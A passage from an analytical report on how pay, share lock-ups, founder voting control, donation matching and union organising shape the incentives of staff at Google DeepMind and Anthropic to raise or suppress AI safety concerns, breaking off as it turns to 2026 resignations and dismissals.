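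The government confirmed in the autumn Budget that the reform would cover the whole economy. But it has not yet chosen between a ban, a time limit and a salary threshold, or said whether existing contracts will be affected, according to A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026). It plans to set out the details in early 2027. An earlier government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but never enacted it.

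The competition regulator, the CMA (2026), favours banning non-compete clauses for people below a salary threshold and limiting their length for everyone above it. Most DeepMind researchers would probably earn too much to benefit from the ban, so they would depend on the time limit. The limit might not help senior staff, because lawyers expect employers to respond with longer garden leave, according to City AM's *Lawyers raise red flags over Labour's non-compete shake-up*. The government has said it will also consult on other restrictive practices.

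### Letters, resignations and a union

Staff can also put pressure on an employer by acting together, even if they own no shares, because they are hard to replace. The OpenAI staff who threatened to leave in November 2023 were protecting their own equity, whatever their other motives. DeepMind's organisers want Google to give up military contracts, and losing those contracts would cost them very little as shareholders. Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, is worth a total of $1.2 billion to Google and Amazon combined, while Alphabet's revenue in 2024 alone was about $350 billion.

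In 2018, thousands of Google staff signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. In response, Google withdrew from the project and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its website in February 2025, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

Later protests achieved less. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) reports that Google dismissed 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus in 2024. In April 2026 about 600 employees signed a letter against classified military work, but Google made its deal with the Pentagon anyway.

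Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had tried to stop that deal. He sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which Turner says senior policy staff did not address until Google had signed. He resigned in June. He also turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his account in July, according to The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*.

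Others chose to unionise. In May 2026, 98% of voting Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind backed a request for recognition, which would let that union and Unite negotiate for at least 1,000 London staff. The vote did not measure support among staff outside the union. The organisers want Google to end military use of its AI by the United States and Israel, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. They have also considered "research strikes", in which staff would stop doing work likely to improve Gemini significantly, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

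Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. The talks produced no deal. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles such disputes, to trigger a ballot that would bind Google, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). At the start of December, staff expected to vote soon.

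Winning the ballot might not give the organisers what they want. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), DeepMind's legal position is that a union may negotiate over matters such as holiday and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies staff work on. If that is right, Google would not have to negotiate over the release of a dangerous model. It might still choose to, because its researchers are scarce and it worries about losing them.

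The clearest concession so far concerns free speech. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over military work, told the BBC that her contract barred her for life from criticising Google. Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who had also resigned, published the clause the same day. Unlike OpenAI's exit agreements, the clause was part of the employment paperwork, so staff could not avoid it by refusing to sign when they left.

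Dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clause. On 30 October a Google executive told them that the company would not enforce it against people who leave, and by 3 November Google had removed the lifelong restriction from new contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google did not change existing contracts, though Steinhorn reports that it is considering amending them. Kirsch had complained through a formal channel in September without result, so the publicity probably mattered more than the complaint.

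Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that safety-minded staff at American labs should organise too, even without a recognised union. US law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, which could include whistleblower protections or the staffing of safety teams. A strike over a purely public danger would not have the same protection, but the essay argues that a lab could hardly dismiss dozens of top researchers at once. This argument is more convincing for a large group than for a small safety team, whose absence might not delay a release. The essay also says staff should act soon, because AI that can do their research would make them much easier to replace.

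## Anthropic: employee shares and founder control in a listed public benefit corporation

Anthropic's employees, like Google DeepMind's, now own shares in a listed company. But unlike Google, Anthropic has no search engine or video site to bring in money if a model is late, and its staff can sell most of their shares only in stages during 2027. The seven founders, who all came from OpenAI, set up a trust with no financial stake in the company to pick most of the directors. They also gave themselves a majority of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and with the employees' help they can overrule the trust.

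### What employees held before the listing

On 30 June 2026 the paper gain on Anthropic's outstanding stock options was $98.2 billion, of which $50.1 billion had vested, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The other $48.1 billion, or 49%, depended on the holders keeping their jobs. If a delay and a dismissal are equally likely, an employee with that mix should expect to lose more from the dismissal unless the delay would cut Anthropic's value by about half.

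Anthropic also had yet to record $23.7 billion of RSU costs, mostly for work that staff had not yet done. Companies measure this cost at the share's value when it is granted, so a share granted at $26 still counts as $26 after the price reaches $83. The RSUs could therefore be worth much more than $23.7 billion to staff.

The $98.2 billion averages $18.5 million for each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, but few are likely to have a gain close to that. Some of the options belong to top executives. At the listing price, the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, has a gain of $1.1 billion on his hiring grant, including any unvested options. The headcount is also from 30 September, three months after the options figure, and Anthropic was hiring fast.

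Most of the gain probably belongs to people who joined early. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, less than a fifth of the later number. The average fixed price of the options was $2.89, a ninth of the share price in April 2026, so Anthropic must have granted most of them when the company was worth far less. If the 940 early employees all stayed and hold 90% of the gain, they would average $94 million each, and the other 4,360 would average $2.3 million. The $18.5 million figure also excludes RSUs and any shares that employees own outright.

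A safety researcher who joined in 2023 may have tens of millions of dollars in vested options, while a colleague on the same team who joined in 2026 has almost nothing vested.

### What waiting was worth

Anthropic's 2025 buyback valued the company at $61.5 billion, The Decoder reported. At the listing in November 2026, investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The second valuation is 24 times the first so, ignoring dilution, someone who sold the maximum of $2 million in 2025 could have had $49 million by waiting. The true figure is lower because Anthropic issued many new shares in between.

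In April 2026 Anthropic completed a tender offer for 179.9 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion. The sellers included current and former employees, who offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy. The table shows what 10,000 of those shares would have sold for later. The prices after the listing come from Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

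| Date | Price per share | Value of 10,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Tender offer, April 2026 | $25.91 | $259,000 |
| Listing price, 18 November | $83.00 | $830,000 |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $1,115,000 |
| Close, 19 November | $97.19 | $972,000 |
| Close, 20 November | $88.30 | $883,000 |

The shares employees sold in April were worth more than three times as much at the listing price seven months later, $10.3 billion more than the sellers had received.

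Nobody could count on that in April. An employee with nearly all their savings in one company has good reason to sell some shares even if they expect the price to rise. Those who kept their shares had more money tied to the share price when the company listed. This was partly their choice, since investors were asking to buy more. Some may have kept shares to donate, because Anthropic adds shares of its own to certain employee donations.

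The share price fell 9% between the first and second day's close, as investors worried about insiders selling and about AI stocks in general. If a delayed release lowered the price by 5%, the effect would be hard to distinguish from swings like that, though colleagues might still blame the person who asked for the delay.

### When employees can sell

Employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day, but press reports differ on which results allow them to sell the next 35%. Mint described them as the company's "first quarterly results", which a reader might take to mean the first quarter of 2027. IBTimes UK, working from the filing, said they were the annual results for 2026.

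The filing supports IBTimes UK's account. Its release schedule, reproduced by Financial Express, allows up to 1.7 billion shares to be sold from the second full trading day after the 2026 annual results. The first-day limit of 10% covered up to 316 million shares, so 35% would be about 1.1 billion, which fits within that release and leaves room for other holders' shares. No earlier release in the schedule is tied to results. Mint's wording may not be a mistake, since the annual results will be the first that Anthropic publishes as a listed company. The market strategist Michael Kramer expects them in January 2027.

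| Date | Who may sell | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Employees, and directors and officers other than founders | 10% of holdings |
| From 15 December 2026 | Outside investors who own less than 0.5% of the company | Staged |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | Employees | Up to another 35% |
| After first-quarter 2027 results, or mid-May 2027 if earlier | Founders | Up to 29% |
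| After third-quarter 2027 results, or 18 November 2027 if earlier | Founders | The rest |

The employees' remaining 55% becomes available for sale in later stages, all of which end by 18 November 2027. To sell those shares, most employees must use a 10b5-1 plan, a written instruction that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between setting up a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic makes many employees wait 60. At other large technology companies, such plans are mainly for senior executives, while ordinary staff only have to avoid selling in certain periods. Mint reports that a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees told Business Insider the plans could make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive financial information with staff.

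### A damaging finding during the lock-up

Suppose that a safety researcher with 100,000 vested shares sold 10,000 of them on the first day, and in December finds a serious flaw in Anthropic's newest model. The share price is $83, and news of the flaw would lower it by 5%. If the news comes out at once, the researcher loses

90,000 × $83 × 5% = $373,500.

If it comes out after the researcher has sold another 35,000 shares, the loss is

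55,000 × $83 × 5% = $228,250.

Keeping quiet for a month or two would therefore save the researcher about $145,000.

The law removes part of this temptation. Insiders may not trade on important information that the public lacks, so a researcher who knows how serious the flaw is may have to skip the sale. But the researcher can sell lawfully if the flaw is public or too minor to matter to investors. Making it public would cost the researcher $373,500. They could avoid that loss by deciding that the flaw is minor, and an outsider would struggle to show that the decision was dishonest. The researcher could also postpone a worrying test until after the sale.

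A selling plan set up before the discovery helps, because the sales go ahead on fixed dates whatever the researcher learns. The researcher can then sell without having to judge the flaw minor. They would still get a better price for every sale made before the news comes out, and they know when those sales are. A researcher without a plan is worse off, because they cannot lawfully set one up while they know about the flaw, and once it is public they may have to wait another 60 days.

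Slow selling also helps safety, because people who cannot sell their shares have to worry about accidents. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could cause damage too large to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If Anthropic released a model in early 2027 and it caused a disaster that summer, the founders would still own at least 71% of the shares covered by their lock-up. Employees can sell more of their vested shares by then, so the lock-up gives them less reason to worry about an accident late in the year.

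### The trust, the founders and the employees

Anthropic has five classes of shares. Three of them carry votes but no claim on the company's profits.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, employees, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
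| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| F | The seven founders jointly | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust as "financially disinterested". In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston has noted that this gave the Trust's appointees a majority.

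Four of the trust's five seats are filled. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them is best known for work on AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the filing closely in his newsletter thezvi, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

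The trustees act mainly by choosing directors. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and they have no authority over strategy or daily management. If they thought that a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the board or appoint directors who agreed with them. Those directors may not be as disinterested as the trustees, since the lock-up covers directors other than the founders, which suggests that some of them own shares. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

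The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. General votes cover most shareholder matters, including electing the three directors the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority normally decides. The founders also own about 22% of the Class A shares, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*. If they vote those shares the same way as the Class F share, they have about 61% of the general vote.

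Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the Class F share. At many companies with powerful founders, the extra votes are attached to the founders' own shares, so a founder who sells too many loses control. Anthropic's founders don't have that reason to keep their shares. They could sell or donate nearly all of them and remain in charge, with almost as little financial interest as the trustees. So far they have sold very little. In the listing, each founder offered about 3.4 million shares (worth roughly $280 million at the final price) out of more than 240 million.

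### When founders and employees can overrule the trust

The founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. The founders vote through the Class F share and the employees through Class E. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that changes to the Class T share have their own conditions, so the founders' 50.1% of the general vote does not appear to be enough without the employees. It adds that some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders, and overruling the trust may well be one of them.

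The power to overrule the trust also depends on enough founders staying. If fewer than three of them remain eligible to vote the Class F share for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. When it ends, Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying anything for them, while the trust keeps its right to elect most of the board. The trust would therefore reach its strongest position only about a year and a half after the number of eligible founders fell below three. Mowshowitz expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates the most dramatic advances in AI, so the founders would be in charge during the most important decisions.

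Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic allocates Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. If votes are exactly proportional to pledges, an early employee who has pledged a million shares has 100 times the votes of a colleague who has pledged 10,000. Employees who have pledged nothing and recent recruits with few shares to pledge may have hardly any say.

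One argument for this arrangement is that it gives the most votes to the people who have given up the most money, since they will not get rich from the shares they have promised to give away. But they still want their charities to receive more money, and the shares they have kept will rise or fall in value with the company. The largest pledges can come only from people with the largest holdings, who are mostly early employees. Many have worked with the founders for years, and some presumably report to them.

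TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024) describes how outsiders saw the trust before the founders had a Class F share. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not.

The new shares make such a dismissal easier to reverse. If the trust replaced several directors and the new board dismissed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, staff could help the founders overrule the trust by voting. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get Altman back. Trustees who expected to lose the vote might not try to remove Amodei.

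The same rule gives employees a power that OpenAI's staff never had. If the founders wanted to overrule the trust to release a dangerous model, employees with enough Class E votes could refuse to help, and could do so without resigning. A safety researcher who joined early and pledged a lot of shares may have more influence in such a dispute than their job title suggests.

### Whether founder control removes shareholder pressure

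Anthropic planned the extra votes to help protect its leaders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Even an investment fund that bought every Class A share on the market could not vote out a director for delaying a model. Anthropic told buyers this in the filing and warned that its decisions might conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

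Founder control can fail when the founders disagree. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes generally follow the split among Class A votes, and outside investors could then decide the result. With seven founders, a deadlock requires an abstention or a departure, but a dispute over safety is the kind of argument that could divide them three against three. Even then, investors could decide only general votes, and the trust would still choose four directors.

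Employees with enough shares could sue the directors of a public benefit corporation over a reckless release, just as investors could over a costly delay. The minimum holding needed to sue was $2 million, or only about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the listing price. Neither group would win easily, because directors have freedom in how they balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit.

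Anthropic can come under financial pressure without any vote or lawsuit. It had committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power, according to an amendment to the filing reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It must pay for much of that computing power whether or not it uses it. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion. At that rate, it would take 13 years of revenue to cover the commitments, so the company has to keep growing fast.

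Anthropic can nevertheless afford a short delay. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its listing and a private share sale raised another $107 billion, nearly all of it for the company. Losing a whole quarter's revenue would cost about 7% of the combined sum. Delaying one model would cost far less, since customers could still pay for the older ones. If managers said that Anthropic could not afford to wait three months for more safety tests, these figures would be good evidence against that claim. They do not show that it could afford a pause of several years.

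The larger weakness in the claim is that the founders are shareholders too, so Class F protects their decisions from other investors' interest in the share price but not from their own. Each founder held between 241 million and 245 million shares at the end of September, including some options and RSUs, according to Financial Express. At the listing price, each holding was worth about $20 billion. A delay that lowered the share price by 5% would cost each founder about $1 billion on paper, or about $200 million if they give away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged to do, though the pledge is not legally binding.

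Like the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's charitable arm will have less to spend if a delay lowers the company's share price. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of its total, into a public benefit fund that it owns. These were worth $70 billion at the listing price. IBTimes UK reported that the board may add more if the share price reaches certain milestones.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

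In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, but the filing Anthropic published the next month was more guarded. Mowshowitz concluded that the company would accept evaluators working inside it but would carry out the rest of the "Pacing the Frontier" plan only if the whole industry did. Anthropic also told investors that it expected to lose to its rivals unless it achieved "closing the loop", its term for AI that helps to build better AI. If it believes this, it will find it very hard to stop before its rivals do.

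Suppose, using invented figures, that a six-month pause by Anthropic alone would cut its value by 20%, because rivals would take its customers, while a pause by every frontier lab would cut it by 5%. A founder with $20 billion of shares would lose $4 billion in the first case and $1 billion in the second. A founder who cared only about money would prefer no pause, but would much rather call for a joint pause than pause alone.

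Someone who cared only about safety might also refuse to slow down alone, for fear of handing the lead to less careful companies, so the refusal is weak evidence of the founders' motives. Amodei's call for a joint slowdown is slightly better evidence of sincerity, because he made it about two months before selling shares to the public, when a lower valuation would have cost him money. But he risked little if investors doubted that the other labs would ever agree, and a slowdown that kept the leading companies in the same order might even have benefited Anthropic.

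The filing may also make Anthropic look less cautious than it is. Companies write such documents to attract investors and protect themselves from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic did warn that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, according to NDTV Profit, but that wording only permits a pause and does not commit the company to one.

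The trustees could press Anthropic to slow down even if its competitors did not, and they would lose no money by doing so. They would need at least four directors to agree, and those directors would have to get the founders, who run the company, to obey. If the founders refused and tried to overrule the trust, the outcome could depend on the employees with the largest charitable pledges, most of whom would also have a lot of their own money in Anthropic shares.

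## Anthropic's donation match and the safety groups it funds

Anthropic adds its own shares to those its staff pledge to charity, which gives them a strong reason to pledge. About half of employees take part, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. Some of this money will probably go to groups that study AI safety, including some that might review Anthropic's own work.

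### How the match works

An employee gives vested shares to a charity or to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which the donor can recommend grants later. Anthropic then makes a matching gift of Class N shares, which carry no general vote. NDTV Profit explains that these usually turn into ordinary shares when they pass to someone unconnected with the company. A charity should therefore be able to sell them at the market price.

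Anthropic matches early employees' share donations three to one, on up to half of their equity grant. It matches later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter. According to Protos, the prospectus applies the lower rate to staff whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024. The prospectus is better evidence than the online accounts that date the change to 2025.

Suppose two employees each received a grant of 100,000 shares, now fully vested, and each donates as much as Anthropic will match. The table values the shares at the listing price of $83 and ignores tax.

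| | Offer letter before 17 May 2024 | Offer letter on or after 17 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the employee gives | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Shares Anthropic adds | 150,000 | 25,000 |
| Shares the charity receives | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Value to the charity | $16.6 million | $4.15 million |
| Value of the shares the employee keeps | $4.15 million | $6.225 million |

The early employee gives up $4.15 million and the charity receives four times as much. In practice the gap between the two groups is wider, because early employees generally received many more shares.

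### How much money is involved

Anthropic contributed about $540 million in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it recorded an expense of about $2 billion to match shares employees donated in August. It settled the match in October with about 28 million Class N shares, or roughly $71 each, Protos reported.

Most of that growth came from the share price. In September 2025, investors paid the equivalent of $14.10 a share. At that price, $540 million would have been about 38 million shares, more than Anthropic gave for the August donations.

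Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that employees made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and the company would add about $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. If so, Anthropic will add an average of 2.3 shares for each one pledged, which suggests that about two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the three-for-one match.

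The seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* had put it at $37.8 billion in March 2026, and the founders had not raised the percentage in between. Based on figures in Financial Express, they own about 1.7 billion shares, so the 550 million reserved shares could not match their whole pledge even at one for one.

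Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds another 5% of the shares, may give money to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or fund work on AI's effects on jobs. It may not use its shares for lobbying or political donations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Together, the fund, the founders' pledge and the donation match set aside roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares for public purposes.

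The board may give the fund another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises 50%. UA.News reported that the first threshold is a share price of about $124.50. At that price, the fund's existing shares would be worth about $105 billion and the extra 2% about $42 billion. If delaying a model kept the price just below the threshold, the fund could therefore lose much more than it would from the lower price alone. But the board does not have to issue the extra shares, and doing so would dilute everyone else's.

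These sums depend on the share price and on people keeping their promises. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told AsiaOne that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give little at first, though he expects Anthropic's donors to follow through eventually.

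### What a pledge does to a person's interests

Someone who pledges shares but can still withdraw the pledge has the same personal interest in the share price as before, because they could keep the money. Once they have given the shares away, they lose no money if the price falls. They may still want the price to stay high until the charity sells, so that it has more to spend.

Take the early employee in the table, and suppose that they find a flaw in a model. Reporting it would lower the share price by 5%, or $4.15. If they had kept all 100,000 shares, they would lose

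100,000 × $4.15 = $415,000.

If they have given away half and the charity has not yet sold, they lose $207,500 of their own money. The charity loses

200,000 × $4.15 = $830,000.

Together, the employee and the charity lose two and a half times as much as the employee would have lost alone. Whether this makes the employee more reluctant to report the flaw depends on how much they value the charity's money. If they value a dollar for the charity at 25 cents of their own, the gift doesn't change how much they feel they would lose. If they value it at more than that, they feel they would lose more. At the one-for-one match rate, the break-even value is 50 cents.

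At the three-for-one rate, the charity receives $4 for each dollar an employee gives up, so an employee who values each of those four dollars at less than 25 cents would do better to keep the money. People who accept the match probably value them at more than that, though some give for other reasons, such as tax relief, reputation or the votes that come with pledged shares. Even so, the match can easily give a generous employee a larger interest in the share price than a selfish colleague has, at least until the charity sells.

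The same applies to the founders. If they keep their promises, their charities would bear four-fifths of any fall in the value of the founders' shares.

Dismissal can also cost a charity more than it costs the employee. Someone dismissed with 20,000 unvested shares loses $1.66 million at the listing price. If they were on the three-for-one rate, had meant to give those shares away and were still within the limit, the charity misses out on $6.64 million. This gives altruistic staff an unusual reason to stay at Anthropic and avoid quarrels with their managers, because they might feel free to give up their own money for a principle but find it harder to give up money that would have bought malaria nets.

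A charitable motive may also be harder to recognise as a bias. Most people know to distrust their own greed, so a researcher who stands to get rich from a release may try to correct for it. But someone who expects the release to save thousands of lives through donations can favour it with a clear conscience.

On the other hand, someone who gives away half of their shares has shown they care about other people, and a dangerous model could hurt many of them. The conflict should be weakest for donors whose cause is AI safety. Hiding a serious flaw to raise money for safety research would defeat the purpose of the donation, unless the donor had persuaded themselves that the flaw was minor. Donors to global health or animal welfare don't have this check, because their charities could do more good with the extra money whatever happened to the model.

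### Where the money may go

Nobody has published a full list of the charities that have received Anthropic shares or expect to. UA.News reported that TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes that do the most good per dollar. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined, according to Transformer.

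A large share of these donations may go to causes unrelated to AI. GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular with effective altruists, mainly recommends health programmes such as malaria prevention. If most of the money goes to such programmes, Anthropic's critics and evaluators won't depend on it much. But AI safety is a small field, and a modest fraction of the money would transform it. TechCrunch estimates that the employees' pledges and the match total about $76 billion. A tenth of that would be $7.6 billion, almost as much as Coefficient Giving, a leading funder of AI safety, has directed to all its causes since 2014.

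Coefficient, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is also connected to Anthropic through its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic early. AsiaOne reported that a spokesperson told the New York Times the couple had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it. They have not disclosed which nonprofit.

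Because of the transfer, Moskovitz and Tuna no longer get richer when Anthropic's share price rises. But if the nonprofit still owns the shares, it has more to give away when the price is high, and its donors may care about that. They have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot find out whether it has sold the shares or funds groups that judge Anthropic.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He led work on the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. The policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Transformer reported that Karnofsky has acknowledged Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might do such reviews.

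The nonprofit METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, takes money from large labs. In March 2026, three AI safety organisations had no published policy on gifts from lab employees: the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The journalists who cover these conflicts face similar questions about their own funding. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, does not take money from frontier AI companies or personal donations from their employees.

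The Public Benefit Fund is not allowed to make political donations, but Anthropic itself has given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. Employees had given another $401,250 to the campaigns of four such candidates by March 2026, according to Transformer. These gifts give Anthropic and its staff more influence over which kinds of regulation have well-funded supporters, but they do not simply serve the company's share price, because the candidates may well vote for laws that Anthropic finds costly.

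### Dependence on one company's shares

A safety group that relies on these donations could come to depend on Anthropic's share price and on the goodwill of its employees. A fall in the share price can shrink a group's budget for reasons unrelated to its work. A gift of 200,000 shares would have lost almost $1.8 million in value between the close of Anthropic's first day of trading and the close of its second. If a nonprofit waiting for that gift had found a dangerous flaw in an Anthropic model, it would have had a financial reason to delay publishing until it had received and sold the shares.

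The donors' goodwill may matter more, since it affects which groups get money at all. One commenter on an effective altruism forum predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer expects a lot of money to go to groups whose work feeds into Anthropic's safety policies, and little to groups such as PauseAI and MIRI, which want to stop the development of more powerful AI. This could happen without any cynicism among donors, since people who want Anthropic to stop training frontier models seldom work there.

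Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. This is weak evidence, since funders turn down campaign groups for many reasons and she has an obvious stake in the matter. Karnofsky has argued on the merits for a different strategy, which is to help companies adopt measures that reduce risk without slowing them down. That may be good advice, but it is also the kind of safety work that costs Anthropic's shareholders least, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each consideration influences a donor.

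Donors could narrow the range of opinion without pressuring anyone. Many people at safety nonprofits already share a worldview with Anthropic's staff, and billions of dollars from those staff would help it spread. A young researcher choosing between two projects would notice which one had funding. Fewer people would be paid to write critical reports, even if nobody at Anthropic ever rejected one.

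Charities can reduce their exposure to the share price by selling their shares as soon as they receive them. Suppose a group with an annual budget of $4 million receives 200,000 shares and sells them at the listing price for $16.6 million. That would fund it for about four years, so it could publish a damaging report without worrying about payroll. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has pointed out that this money would also be safer than grants from the crypto exchange FTX. After FTX collapsed in 2022, charities faced demands to return its donations. Donations of legitimately earned Anthropic equity would not carry that risk, even if the AI industry crashed.

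A group that sells donated shares quickly can still lose future gifts if Anthropic's share price falls. AsiaOne reported that the lock-up stops many employees from giving away most of their shares until spring 2027, so a group that hires staff now in the hope of later gifts is exposed to a crash even if it owns no shares. Donor-advised funds can add to the delay, since donors may leave money in them for years. However, the fund can sell the shares at once and invest the proceeds elsewhere, so the delay need not tie the eventual grant to Anthropic's share price.

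The match also lets employees choose the charities, whereas Anthropic can decide where money from the Public Benefit Fund goes. In principle, an early employee who had lost faith in the company could give shares to one of its critics and have Anthropic add three more for each. More than 2,600 people take part, so a charity that offended some of them might keep the support of others. There is no public record of how many have funded critics, and an employee hoping for promotion might hesitate to fund one openly.

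Having many donors protects a charity from the whims of any one of them, but these donors all own Anthropic stock, so a crash in its price would make them all poorer at once. They may also let the same few advisers decide where their money goes. Coefficient now invites donations from anyone able to give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview Philanthropy offers a similar service. If most of Anthropic's new millionaires accept such offers, a few grantmakers will still decide which safety groups grow.

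Many groups could not fully replace the money if they turned it down. Coefficient concedes that it controls a "concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots. A nonprofit that refused gifts from Anthropic's staff might therefore become more dependent on Coefficient, whose main donors invested in Anthropic and whose co-founder works there. For many kinds of technical research, taking the money is probably better than leaving the work undone. The case for accepting it is weaker for an evaluator whose approval Anthropic needs before a release, because the evaluator's main value to the public is its willingness to withhold that approval.

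Donor-advised funds also let people give anonymously. An evaluator that does not know who paid for its work cannot favour the donor, but readers of its report cannot tell whether the money came from Anthropic shares.

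## Speaking out in 2026: a resignation before vesting and three dismissals

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, about two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He warned on X that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and by the next day the post had more than 115 million views. Around the end of that month, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the three said it had punished them for raising concerns or working with outside experts.

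### Coxon's argument

Coxon had spent three years on pre-training research, not safety, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, according to his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish. He moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because it was known for its safety work, and he told the Wall Street Journal that this work had turned out to be sincere. But the Greek news site Reporter.gr reported that he no longer thought any company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down together.

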